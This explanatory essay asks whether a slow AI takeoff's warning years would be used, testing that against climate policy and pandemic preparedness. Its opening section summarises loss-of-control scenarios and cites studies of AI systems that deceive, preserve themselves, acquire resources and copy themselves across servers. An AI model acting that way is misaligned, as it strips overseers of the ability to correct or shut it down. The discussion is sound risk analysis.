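# Do societies use long warning periods? Climate change, pandemics and the ozone layer as tests for a slow AI takeoff

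## What does it mean to say a slow AI takeoff would be wasted?

A slow AI takeoff is the gradual arrival, over years, of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones exist. Many people who study AI risk consider this safer than a sudden jump, because governments, companies and researchers would have time to see trouble coming. Others answer that time alone does little. They point out that societies had decades of warning about climate change and years of warning about pandemics, and wasted most of that time. The best-known counterexample is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries stopped making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The value of a slow takeoff therefore depends partly on how often societies have acted on long warnings,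 and what made them do it.

### Why some researchers fear losing control of AI

The harm in question is usually loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) describe how this could happen in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Developers train an AI system with a reward signal, a score that rises when the system behaves as they want, but the score usually fails to capture everything they intend. The training data also leaves out many situations the system will meet later. The system may therefore pursue something its developers never wanted. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose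 AI* why it may then be hard to correct. Resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. Bengio and colleagues imagine such a system winning people's trust, obtaining money and copying itself across servers. They add that people could also give up control without resisting, if companies and armies hand decisions to AI because rivals who do so are faster and cheaper.

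The evidence for all this is real but thin. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of the properties that loss of control would involve, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This label grades the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Most of the signals came from artificial test settings, and the systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. Serious researchers have given a warning before anyone can prove it right. This is usual for early warnings, and is one reason the older cases are worth studying.

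### Slow and fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability within days to months. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI internationally, says the jump could happen within minutes, leaving people very little time to work out how to control the AI unless they had already done so.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the more familiar 3 percent, at which doubling takes about 23 years. People in a slow takeoff would therefore live through several years at about that 19 percent rate before growth reached 100 percent a year. Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely because a slightly worse version of a technology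 is easier to build than the full version. Somebody will build the worse version first, and a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the world.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in that debate, expected economic growth to stay near 5 percent a year until a sudden catastrophe. If Yudkowsky is right, there may be no economic run-up to waste.

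The terms "slow" and "fast" are also misleading. A "slow" takeoff can bring large changes sooner than a "fast" one, because weaker systems remake the economy along the way. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The older terms have stuck, but "slow" describes the shape of the curve and does not imply that anyone has plenty of time.

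In a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He estimated about a 25 percent chance that this would take less than one year, a 50 percent chance that it would take less than three, and about an 80 percent chance that it would take less than ten. Most of the probability is therefore on periods that are short by the standards of climate negotiations, though Davidson called his numbers far from robust.

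The reasons for preferring a slow takeoff are mostly practical. Developers would find faults in weaker systems, while mistakes are still survivable. Experience with one system would be a better guide to the next, because each would differ only a little from the last. Governments could write rules for a technology they had already seen at work, and outsiders might notice a reckless project early enough to stop it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* develops the case for building powerful AI soon and gradually, which it associates with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. That strategy relies heavily on the assumption that people will use the time, and it loses one of its main justifications if they do not.

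### The argument that the time would be wasted

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna tested that assumption in 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. Krakovna named three advantages of a slow takeoff: people can learn from experience with weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered the same three opportunities and that most of the world's institutions had taken none of them. Governments had learned from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but failed to extend the lessons to a virus that people could pass on without symptoms. Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western countries had at least a month's notice while the disease spread in China, yet most did not stockpile protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were still calling the threat overblown.

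Krakovna concluded that a slow takeoff would not clearly be much safer than a fast one unless more competent institutions are in place when general AI arrives. Krakovna also conceded to a critic that the scramble of early 2020 better resembles a takeoff lasting months. The poor preparation in the years before is a closer match for a slow takeoff. A country could fail at either preparation or response without failing at the other.

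Nate Soares (2022) made a harsher version of the comparison in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. A warning shot is an event, often harmful but limited, that makes a larger future danger plain to the public and to policymakers. In early 2021 Soares had told fellow activists to treat pandemic policy after COVID-19 as a practice run for AI, and by 2022 judged that it had failed. Soares thinks pandemics should be the easier problem, because only a handful of researchers want the riskiest experiments on viruses to continue, whereas enormous economic forces favor rushing ahead with AI, and the case for expecting an AI catastrophe is more abstract. A government that fails on pandemics will therefore probably fail on AI too. This version of the argument can hold even if AI differs from a virus in many ways, so long as the differences make AI harder to deal with.

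Bengio and colleagues observe that societies took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that decades may be too long for AI. The general idea has spread well beyond specialists in either subject. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers reason about AI risk, records the claim that humanity tends to respond only to immediate crises, so waiting means acting too late.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

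1. A slow takeoff would give society years of warning before AI could escape human control.
2. Climate change and pandemics also came with years of warning.
3. Societies left those warnings largely unused.
4. AI resembles climate change and pandemics in the respects that shaped how societies responded.
5. So, by default, society would leave the warning about AI largely unused as well.

"By default" means that nothing important changes first, such as the quality of the institutions. The conclusion is that extra years would improve safety less than one would expect from their number. This does not imply that a slow takeoff is as dangerous as a fast one.

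The first premise is a forecast about AI, so history cannot settle it. Evidence on it comes from economic modeling like Davidson's and from the behavior of AI systems as they improve. Even if AI progresses visibly for years, the danger may not be visible during that time. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this by saying that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. A slow takeoff might cause plenty of economic upheaval but give few clear signs of the harm that researchers fear most.

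The second premise can be checked against documents that show who gave the warning, when, how specific it was and whether people in power received it. The third is harder to check because judging a response requires a counterfactual baseline, the best estimate of what would have happened without it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay similar to Soares's, puts the toll of COVID-19 at between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths. To work out how much of the warning was wasted, one would also have to know how many of those people better preparation would have saved, and how many more would have died with no preparation. Similarly, the planet is warming, but it might have been warming faster without the response to climate change.

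Supporting the fourth premise requires showing that the causes of past delays also apply to AI. If governments delayed action on climate change because the costs fell on present voters and the benefits on future ones, then it matters whether action on AI would divide costs and benefits the same way. The essay *Warning shots* rejects the comparison entirely, arguing that AI threatens the politicians themselves. The final step generalizes from a few past cases to a new one, so it depends on how those cases were selected, and critics say that pessimists have chosen ones that support their conclusion.

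### How to tell whether a society used a warning

We can judge whether a society wasted a warning by comparing two lengths of time. The warning period runs from the first credible expert warning of a harm until it is too late to avoid the harm. The response lag runs from the same warning until measures that match the size of the threat are in force. A society has used a warning if its response lag was shorter than the warning period. It has partly used the warning if it reduced the harm but did not avoid it.

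A hypothetical town draws all its water from one field of wells. In year 0, hydrologists publish evidence that solvent from an old factory is spreading underground and will permanently ruin the wells in year 30, so the warning period is 30 years. If the town completes an underground barrier in year 18, the response lag is 18 years and the town has used the warning, even if residents spent the first decade arguing about the cost. If it completes the barrier in year 36, the lag is 36 years and the wells are already ruined. If it completes a cheaper barrier in year 25 that saves half the wells, it has partly used the warning. If the full barrier takes ten years to build, the town must start by year 20, while the water still tastes good.

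Let W be the year of the warning, M the year in which adequate measures take effect, and N the year after which nobody can avoid the harm. The response lag is M − W and the warning period is N − W, so the lag is shorter than the period exactly when M comes before N. The choice of W therefore affects how slow the society looks, but not whether it used the warning. This matters because historians can disagree about who warned first, and somebody can nearly always find an early paper that foresaw a disaster. A fair starting date is the point at which specialists had published a mechanism that their colleagues could check.

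Real cases seldom supply a clean N. Climate damage, for instance, builds up with every decade of emissions, so the verdict there has to be one of degree. Four facts make the cases comparable all the same:

- the date of the first credible warning;
- the date of the first binding action, meaning a law or treaty that people had to obey, as opposed to a pledge or a research program;
- the date by which most of the hazard was gone;
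- the harm done by then.

The second and third dates can be far apart, because a government may legislate early but too weakly. Without the last item, a rescue that came after most of the damage would count as a success.

For AI, how long societies took to respond to past threats matters as much as whether they used their warning. A society that took 20 years to respond to a threat that allowed 50 used its warning, but the same response would be too slow for a threat that allowed five. AI may well be the second kind of threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that advanced AI will produce a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade, while human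 brains and institutional schedules still limit how fast decisions are made. Response times vary, however. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Krakovna that most institutions had acted on COVID-19 within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus, but it would be quick in a takeoff that lasted years.

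## Has the response to climate change been a failure or a partial success?

By the definitions above, governments have partly used the warning about climate change. The warming that analysts expect this century has fallen by about a degree since 2015. But climate change is the pessimists' main example of a wasted warning, because scientists gave governments a credible forecast almost half a century ago and humanity will probably emit more carbon dioxide (CO2) in 2026 than in any earlier year. How much credit governments deserve depends on what their response is compared with and how much of the improvement they caused.

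### The warnings and the treaties

In 1965 scientists advising US President Lyndon Johnson reported that CO2 from coal, oil and gas was building up in the air and might measurably change the climate by 2000. The only remedy they discussed was making the Earth reflect more sunlight, for example by scattering bright particles over the oceans, and they did not mention burning less fuel.

In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, still uses 3°C as its best estimate. The Charney report is a fair starting point for the warning period because the panel drew on physical models that other specialists could check. Oil company scientists were making similar forecasts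 around the same time.

The warning reached the wider public on June 23, 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99 percent certain the recent warming was not natural variation. Governments set up the IPCC later that year. In 1992 they signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, promising to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Rich countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

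In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialized countries agreed to binding cuts that would bring their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified the treaty, and China and India had no limits under it. It took effect in 2005, 26 years after the Charney report. No international limit on emissions was in force before then, though a few countries had acted on their own, including Finland, which introduced the first carbon tax in 1990.

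The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach. Nearly every country joined, and they set a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels while trying for 1.5°C. But each government writes its own pledge, and nobody can force it to keep that pledge.

CO2 stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends mostly on total emissions over time. The timing of emissions is therefore as useful as the timing of treaties for judging the response. Stainforth and Brzezinski calculate in *More than half of all CO2 emissions since 1751* that slightly over half of the CO2 people emitted between 1751 and 2019 was released after 1990. By then governments knew about the problem, and the IPCC published its first report that year. The share emitted since 1990 must be higher now, since annual emissions remain far above the average of the previous two centuries.

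### The case for failure

Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the world's emissions with what international climate goals require. Its 2026 report is called *The point of return*. According to *UNEP* (2026), an account of that report by the climate news site Carbon Brief, the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. This figure includes methane and other gases, converted into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. It is very slightly lower than in 2024, but the difference is much smaller than the measurement error. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report, warned against celebrating. Fossil fuel emissions rose, and the small overall decline came from forests and other land, where estimates are very uncertain and swing from year to year.

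UNEP also concluded that the world can no longer hold warming to 1.5°C, even allowing for a brief overshoot of less than a tenth of a degree. In the most ambitious scenario it still considers feasible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has a roughly even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That scenario requires countries to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. Their current pledges, if all are kept, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent.

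UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 on present policies, and Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives 2.6°C if countries meet their latest pledges in full. There is about a one in three chance that warming will be higher than these figures, because UNEP quotes the level that warming has a 66 percent chance of staying below.

Progress has also slowed. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by the independent research project Climate Action Tracker, finds that government action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years", with advances in some countries cancelling out retreats in others. It singles out the United States, Canada and New Zealand for dismantling existing policies. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, reports that over the past decade 63 countries reduced their annual emissions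 by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

The most recent yearly UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya on November 22, 2026, two days late and without a final pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Delegates did settle 36 agenda items, by the count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, and around 80 countries signed a side pledge to get 35 percent of their final energy from electricity by 2035. But 34 years after the framework convention, its members could not agree on a joint statement about fossil fuels, the main cause of climate change.

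Climate change is already causing harm. Climate Action Tracker puts warming at 1.3°C in 2024 and lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 among that year's climate impacts. *Five Facts You Need To Know* (Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, one of UNEP's authors: "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions and now we're facing the consequences."

### The case for partial success

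The same projections are an improvement on those of 2015. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that the policies in force when countries adopted the Paris Agreement were projected to cause warming of just below 4°C. Warming of 2.8°C, as now projected, would still be dangerous, but most of the damage scientists expect grows with every fraction of a degree, so a difference of more than one degree is very large.

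Projections can be wrong, so measured emissions are better evidence. Greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. If the earlier rate had continued for ten more years, the world would have emitted almost 64 billion tonnes in 2025, about 9 percent more than it did. The slowdown is sharper for CO2 alone. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* reports growth of 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent in the decade before.

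Part of this slowdown came from a drop in CO2 emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes. These emissions were about 21 percent lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous ten years, though such estimates are uncertain. Changes in energy contributed more. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than analysts predicted. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Climate Change* which finds that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. China accounts for half of the emissions that renewable energy and electric vehicles avoid worldwide.

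The remaining third still pushes emissions up. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil CO2 emissions to fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, but much of the drop is due to the Iran conflict, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and made oil scarce. Glen Peters, one of its researchers, cautions that one year's fall doesn't mean emissions have peaked unless structural change caused it. Total CO2 emissions will still reach a record of about 43.3 billion tonnes, because fires and forest damage in Southeast Asia more than offset the fall in fossil emissions.

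Optimists also cite governments' pledges, but these are weak evidence that governments have used the warning. According to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*, countries responsible for about 70 percent of global emissions have pledged to reach net zero, the point at which they remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they add. UNEP expects about 2.1°C of warming if every country keeps every pledge. But governments made similar promises in 1992, and UNEP's estimate rose from 1.9°C to 2.1°C in a year, which Rogelj attributes mainly to policy reversals in the United States.

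### Which policies cut emissions

If governments deserve credit for the slowdown, researchers should be able to trace it to their policies. The largest attempt so far, *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser et al., 2024), examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted between 1998 and 2022.

Stechemesser's team started from emissions, whereas most evaluations start from a policy and ask whether it worked. For each country's electricity, industry, buildings and transport sectors, they used a statistical method with machine learning to find sudden drops in emissions that comparable countries did not share. They then checked which policies had come into force around the time of each drop. This order guards against the common error of choosing a famous policy and looking for evidence that it succeeded.

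One study found 63 cases in which policy had caused a large drop in emissions. Together these saved between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2. Most of the successes involved several policies. Bans, building codes and subsidies did much better when governments combined them with a tax or another price on carbon than when they used them alone. In the British power sector, for example, a minimum carbon price worked alongside support for renewables and a plan to close coal plants.

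Even the upper estimate is less than a twentieth of one year's fossil emissions, which seems to support the pessimists. But the method detects only large, abrupt changes. It would miss a policy that lowers emissions by 1 percent a year for twenty years, or one that makes solar panels cheaper in other countries. The 63 cases are therefore a minimum, and 63 in 1,500 is not the policies' success rate.

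Eskander and Fankhauser reached a much higher figure in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (2020). They compared 133 countries from 1999 to 2016 and asked whether emissions per unit of economic output fell faster in countries that had passed more climate laws. They estimated that the laws had prevented 38 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions over that period, roughly a year's worth of global emissions. This approach captures gradual effects but is more open to bias, because a government may find it easier to pass climate laws when its economy is already getting cleaner for other reasons. The true figure probably lies between the two estimates, both of which are well above zero.

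### Where the missing degree went

Expected warming fell from just under 4°C to 2.8°C for at least three reasons. Governments adopted policies and clean technology became cheap, both of which reduced harm, but analysts also corrected their forecasts, which lowered the estimate without reducing harm.

The argument about forecasts centers on RCP8.5, a scenario climate modelers published around 2011. In it, greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square meter in 2100, and warming passes 4°C by the end of the century. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many later studies treated it as what would happen if nobody acted. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that it required an already implausible fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. If they are right, using RCP8.5 as the baseline credits the world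 with avoiding a future that was never likely.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the scenario the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, showing that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had stayed within about 1 percent of it. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because emission scenarios differ little in their first decades and spread apart later. A good match up to 2020 is therefore weak evidence about coal use in 2080. Forecasters can also underestimate near-term emissions. Katz-Rosene (2026) points out in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that CO2 emissions are now above all the main scenarios in the newest set for climate models, including the one labelled "High".

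This dispute affects UNEP's starting figure less than it affects RCP8.5, because UNEP's figure describes where the policies of 2015 were leading. UNEP still had to make assumptions about coal, economic growth and the price of solar panels, and it has since revised its methods. Recent updates show how much such projections can change for technical reasons.

| Year of estimate | UNEP, current policies | UNEP, pledges | Climate Action Tracker, current policies |
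|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |

IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* (2025) gives the UNEP figures for 2024 and 2025. Tandon and Keating explain that new policies and pledges accounted for 0.2°C of the 0.3°C improvement between those years, and changes of method for the other 0.1°C. NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* shows that Climate Action Tracker's figure fell in 2025 largely because its analysts had found a better way to extend China's emissions to 2100. The figure rose again in 2026, mostly because of updated historical data. A change of a tenth of a degree from one year to the next is therefore not evidence of anything governments did.

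Cheap technology is harder to classify, since policy helped to make it cheap. Japan and Germany paid households to install solar panels when they were still expensive, and China supported the factories that later supplied the world. Manufacturers learned to cut costs further as they produced more. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes about 60 percent of the fall in panel prices between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. Some of those policies had other aims, such as energy security or industrial growth, so the climate warning accounts for only part of that share.

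Nobody has divided the whole fall in expected warming among the three causes, but a rough calculation gives a possible range for policy's share. Expected warming has fallen by about 1.1°C since 2015. If changes of method account for a third of that, as they did in UNEP's 2025 update, lower emissions account for about 0.7°C. Policy's contribution would be the full 0.7°C if it had caused all of that directly, or about 0.4°C if all of it had come through cheaper technology and policy was responsible for 60 percent of the fall in price. Slower economic growth in some countries and cheap natural gas in the United States would lower both figures. On these assumptions governments can claim about half of the improvement, though different assumptions could easily give a third or two-thirds.

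### The choice of yardstick

By governments' own targets, the response has failed at 1.5°C and is on course to fail at 2°C. But targets are an awkward standard. Governments adopted the 1.5°C goal only in 2015, when little room remained to meet it, and a less ambitious goal would have made the same emissions look better. Targets can also make the response look better than it is. In UNEP's 2026 report, the gap between countries' pledges for 2035 and the best remaining path to 1.5°C is 16 billion tonnes. The gap would have been 25 billion against the path UNEP used a year earlier. Rogelj stresses that the smaller number is not a sign of progress, because the older path has become unreachable and UNEP now measures against one that allows more warming.

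Economists use a different standard, the path with the lowest combined cost of climate damage and emissions cuts, but they disagree about what that path is. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for this kind of modeling, calculated in 2018 that the best path would let the planet warm by about 3.5°C by 2100. By that standard, a world heading for 2.8°C has done more than enough. In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020), Hänsel and colleagues updated the climate science and damage estimates in Nordhaus's model and ran it with a range of experts' views on how much weight to give future generations. With about three-quarters of those views, the best path stayed within 2°C, which would make the present course far too hot. Clean energy has become cheaper since 2018, which strengthens their case because lower costs justify larger emissions cuts.

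The record looks best in a third comparison, with a world that did not respond. This comparison also matters most for a slow AI takeoff, where the question is how much extra time helps. For climate change, the time has allowed the world to avoid perhaps half a degree of warming so far, and it will avoid more if clean energy keeps growing. But governments took 26 years to bring the first binding international limits into force, and at that pace a ten-year warning period would have ended before any limits took effect. After 47 years, governments still have no measures that match the size of the threat.

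## What was done with the warnings before COVID-19, and after it?

Experts can say that a pandemic is coming but not when. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (2026), a report from a Berlin health conference, cites an estimate that a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has about a 2 percent chance of starting in any given year, or 38 percent over a lifetime. Countries therefore have to stay ready for decades, while masks expire and trained staff leave. Between SARS in 2003 and COVID-19, governments received repeated serious warnings, and almost every one led to something useful, such as a treaty, a stockpile or a new kind of vaccine. But governments let much of this lapse, and much of the rest suited influenza better than a coronavirus. By the earlier definitions, most countries partly used the warnings, and a few in East Asia used them well.

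### The warnings from 2003 to 2019

The SARS coronavirus infected about 8,100 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. Health workers stopped it by isolating patients, which worked because people rarely spread the virus before they felt ill. In 2005 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement under which countries must be able to detect dangerous outbreaks and report them promptly. The new rules took effect in 2007, four years after the outbreak ended, whereas the first international limits on greenhouse gases took 26 years. But the rules carried no penalties and came with little funding. Countries had until 2012 to build the necessary laboratories and surveillance, and by 2014 only 64 of them, about a third, had told WHO that they had done so.

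Some scientists warned about coronaviruses in particular. In 2007 Cheng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong wrote that the SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the habit of eating exotic mammals in southern China, were a "time bomb". Governments focused more on H5N1 bird flu, which was spreading through Asian poultry and killing more than half the people known to have caught it. In November 2005 US President George W. Bush published a national pandemic flu strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Congress provided about $6 billion over the following year, which paid for vaccine factories, antiviral drugs and a large stockpile of protective equipment.

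The reserve proved useful in 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza spread around the world and the United States released about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles. The stockpile's managers didn't replace most of them, because Congress was cutting budgets and they spent what they had on other supplies, such as drugs and vaccines against bioterrorism. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators and 30 million surgical masks, together roughly 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require in a year.

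H1N1 also turned out milder than experts had feared, and critics accused governments of overreacting. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. An independent committee reviewing the response for WHO concluded in 2011 that the world remained ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, but by then the episode had made spending on preparation harder to defend.

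The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people. WHO declared an international emergency more than four months after laboratories had confirmed the outbreak. It later set up an emergencies program to respond faster, and the White House created an office for global health security. In 2018 the Trump administration merged that office into others. Critics said this dismantled the office, while defenders described it as a reorganization.

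Governments also tested their pandemic plans. In October 2016, about 950 British officials and health workers took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. According to the official report, the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. The report listed 22 lessons, and officials had fully acted on only eight of them by June 2020. In Crimson Contagion, a series of US exercises that ended in August 2019, a simulated new influenza virus from China killed 586,000 Americans. Participants disagreed about which agency was in charge and found that the country could not make enough protective equipment to meet its own needs.

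One month later the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had set up after Ebola, published a report warning of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The Board described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during a crisis and then forget about it. The report and Crimson Contagion came too late to change much, because nobody can build mask factories or train thousands of contact tracers in three months. The warnings that governments had time to act on came between 2003 and 2016.

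### Why plans for influenza did not fit

Before COVID-19, the United Kingdom's national risk register ranked pandemic influenza among the most serious threats to the country, and in 2019 an international index placed the country second in the world for preparedness. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public investigation, concluded in its first report (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

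The British strategy dated from 2011 and assumed that a new influenza virus would spread too fast to stop. The plan was to treat the sick, hand out antiviral drugs and keep services running until a vaccine arrived. This is a reasonable approach to influenza, which often passes between people within about three days. COVID-19 spread more slowly at first, so testing, contact tracing and quarantine had a better chance of containing it, but the strategy gave these measures little attention. Antiviral drugs for influenza were also useless against COVID-19.

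Officials had considered other viruses but badly underestimated them. In the 2017 risk register, they estimated that an influenza pandemic might kill up to 750,000 people in Britain, and a newly emerging disease up to 100. In early 2016, officials had run a smaller exercise about an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus that kills about a third of the people known to have caught it. Participants asked for plans for quarantine and contact tracing, but officials did little in response. The Inquiry also found that ministers rarely heard dissenting scientific advice, and that preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union had taken staff away from pandemic work.

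Some of the preparation was useful anyway. After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and the government adapted it into the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Stocks of protective equipment bought for influenza also helped hospitals through the first weeks. Britain had therefore responded to a general warning of a pandemic with general tools, but it lacked those that depended on how a particular virus behaves, even though SARS and MERS had already shown how dangerous coronaviruses could be.

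### What the warnings achieved

Vaccine research is the best argument that the warnings weren't wasted. SARS and MERS led scientists to study the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells. In 2017 researchers published a way to hold the MERS spike in the shape that best trains the immune system, and several COVID-19 vaccines used the same method. The US military's research agency had also funded work on vaccines made from messenger RNA (mRNA). This molecule carries instructions for making a protein, so developers can adapt a vaccine to a new virus by changing the instructions.

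Scientists had made promising Ebola vaccines years before the 2014 epidemic, but no company saw a profit in testing them. In response, Norway, Germany, Japan and two large charities launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 with $460 million to fund vaccines that lacked commercial backing. By 2018 CEPI was supporting a MERS vaccine at the University of Oxford, and the Oxford team later used the same method against COVID-19. Without this earlier work, the vaccines of 2020 would almost certainly have taken longer.

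South Korea learned from its mistakes in the 2015 MERS outbreak. One traveler brought in the virus, which infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38. The health ministry at first kept the hospitals' names secret. Parliament then gave health officials access to phone-location and card-payment records for tracing contacts, and regulators gained the power to approve new tests quickly in an emergency. Hospitals added isolation rooms. In December 2019, the disease control agency was already running an exercise about a mysterious coronavirus.

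During the 2003 SARS outbreak, officials in Taipei sealed off a hospital with infected patients, staff and visitors inside. Taiwan's government built a central command center the next year, strengthened its quarantine laws, and required hospitals and local authorities to keep reserves of protective equipment. Taiwan maintained these reserves between SARS and COVID-19, but the United States did not maintain its stockpile.

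### Did earlier outbreaks predict success in 2020?

South Korea and Taiwan might have done well for reasons other than preparation, so the table compares seven places. It uses the Global Health Security Index, a 2019 ranking of 195 countries by how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The first year of the pandemic is the fairest test of preparation, because few people had received a vaccine by the end of 2020.

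| Place | Rank in the 2019 index | Earlier coronavirus outbreak | Confirmed COVID-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | None of any size | About 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | None of any size | About 1,100 |
| Canada | 5 | SARS | About 410 |
| South Korea | 9 | MERS | About 18 |
| New Zealand | 35 | None of any size | About 5 |
| Vietnam | 50 | SARS | About 0.4 |
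| Taiwan | Not ranked | SARS | About 0.3 |

Ru, Yang and Zou (2021) tested the idea more widely in *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic: The Role of the SARS Imprint*. They found that in countries where people had died of SARS, the public searched for information about the new virus earlier and governments acted sooner. An effect of SARS is plausible but hard to separate from the effect of geography. Most places that suffered from SARS are in or near East Asia, where people already wore masks when ill and had more reason to worry about news from Wuhan. Taiwan is also an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed.

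A past outbreak seems to make a good response more likely, but countries can forget its lessons, and they can also do well without one. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, and a public inquiry urged hospitals to protect their staff without waiting for scientific certainty. Ontario bought about 55 million N95 respirators and then let them expire. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS but kept COVID-19 deaths very low by closing its borders and locking down early.

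The index looks worse. The two countries it ranked highest had some of the highest death rates in the world, and Haider and colleagues reported in 2020 that scores did not correlate with how quickly countries detected the virus or how many people died. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which covered 177 countries up to September 2021, Bollyky and colleagues (2022) also found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Countries whose people trusted their government and each other did have fewer infections. The team calculated that infections worldwide might have been 40 percent lower if people everywhere had trusted each other at least as much as Danes do. This assumes that trust itself caused the difference, which a comparison between countries cannot prove.

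Ledesma and colleagues (2023) defended the index in an evaluation. High-scoring countries tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19, and to count deaths more completely. Once the researchers corrected for both, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality, although the United States still did much worse than its score implied. Even in 2019, the index had ranked it 175th for access to health care. Several of the researchers had helped to build the index, but their corrections are sensible. The index probably measures real capacity but not whether leaders will use it.

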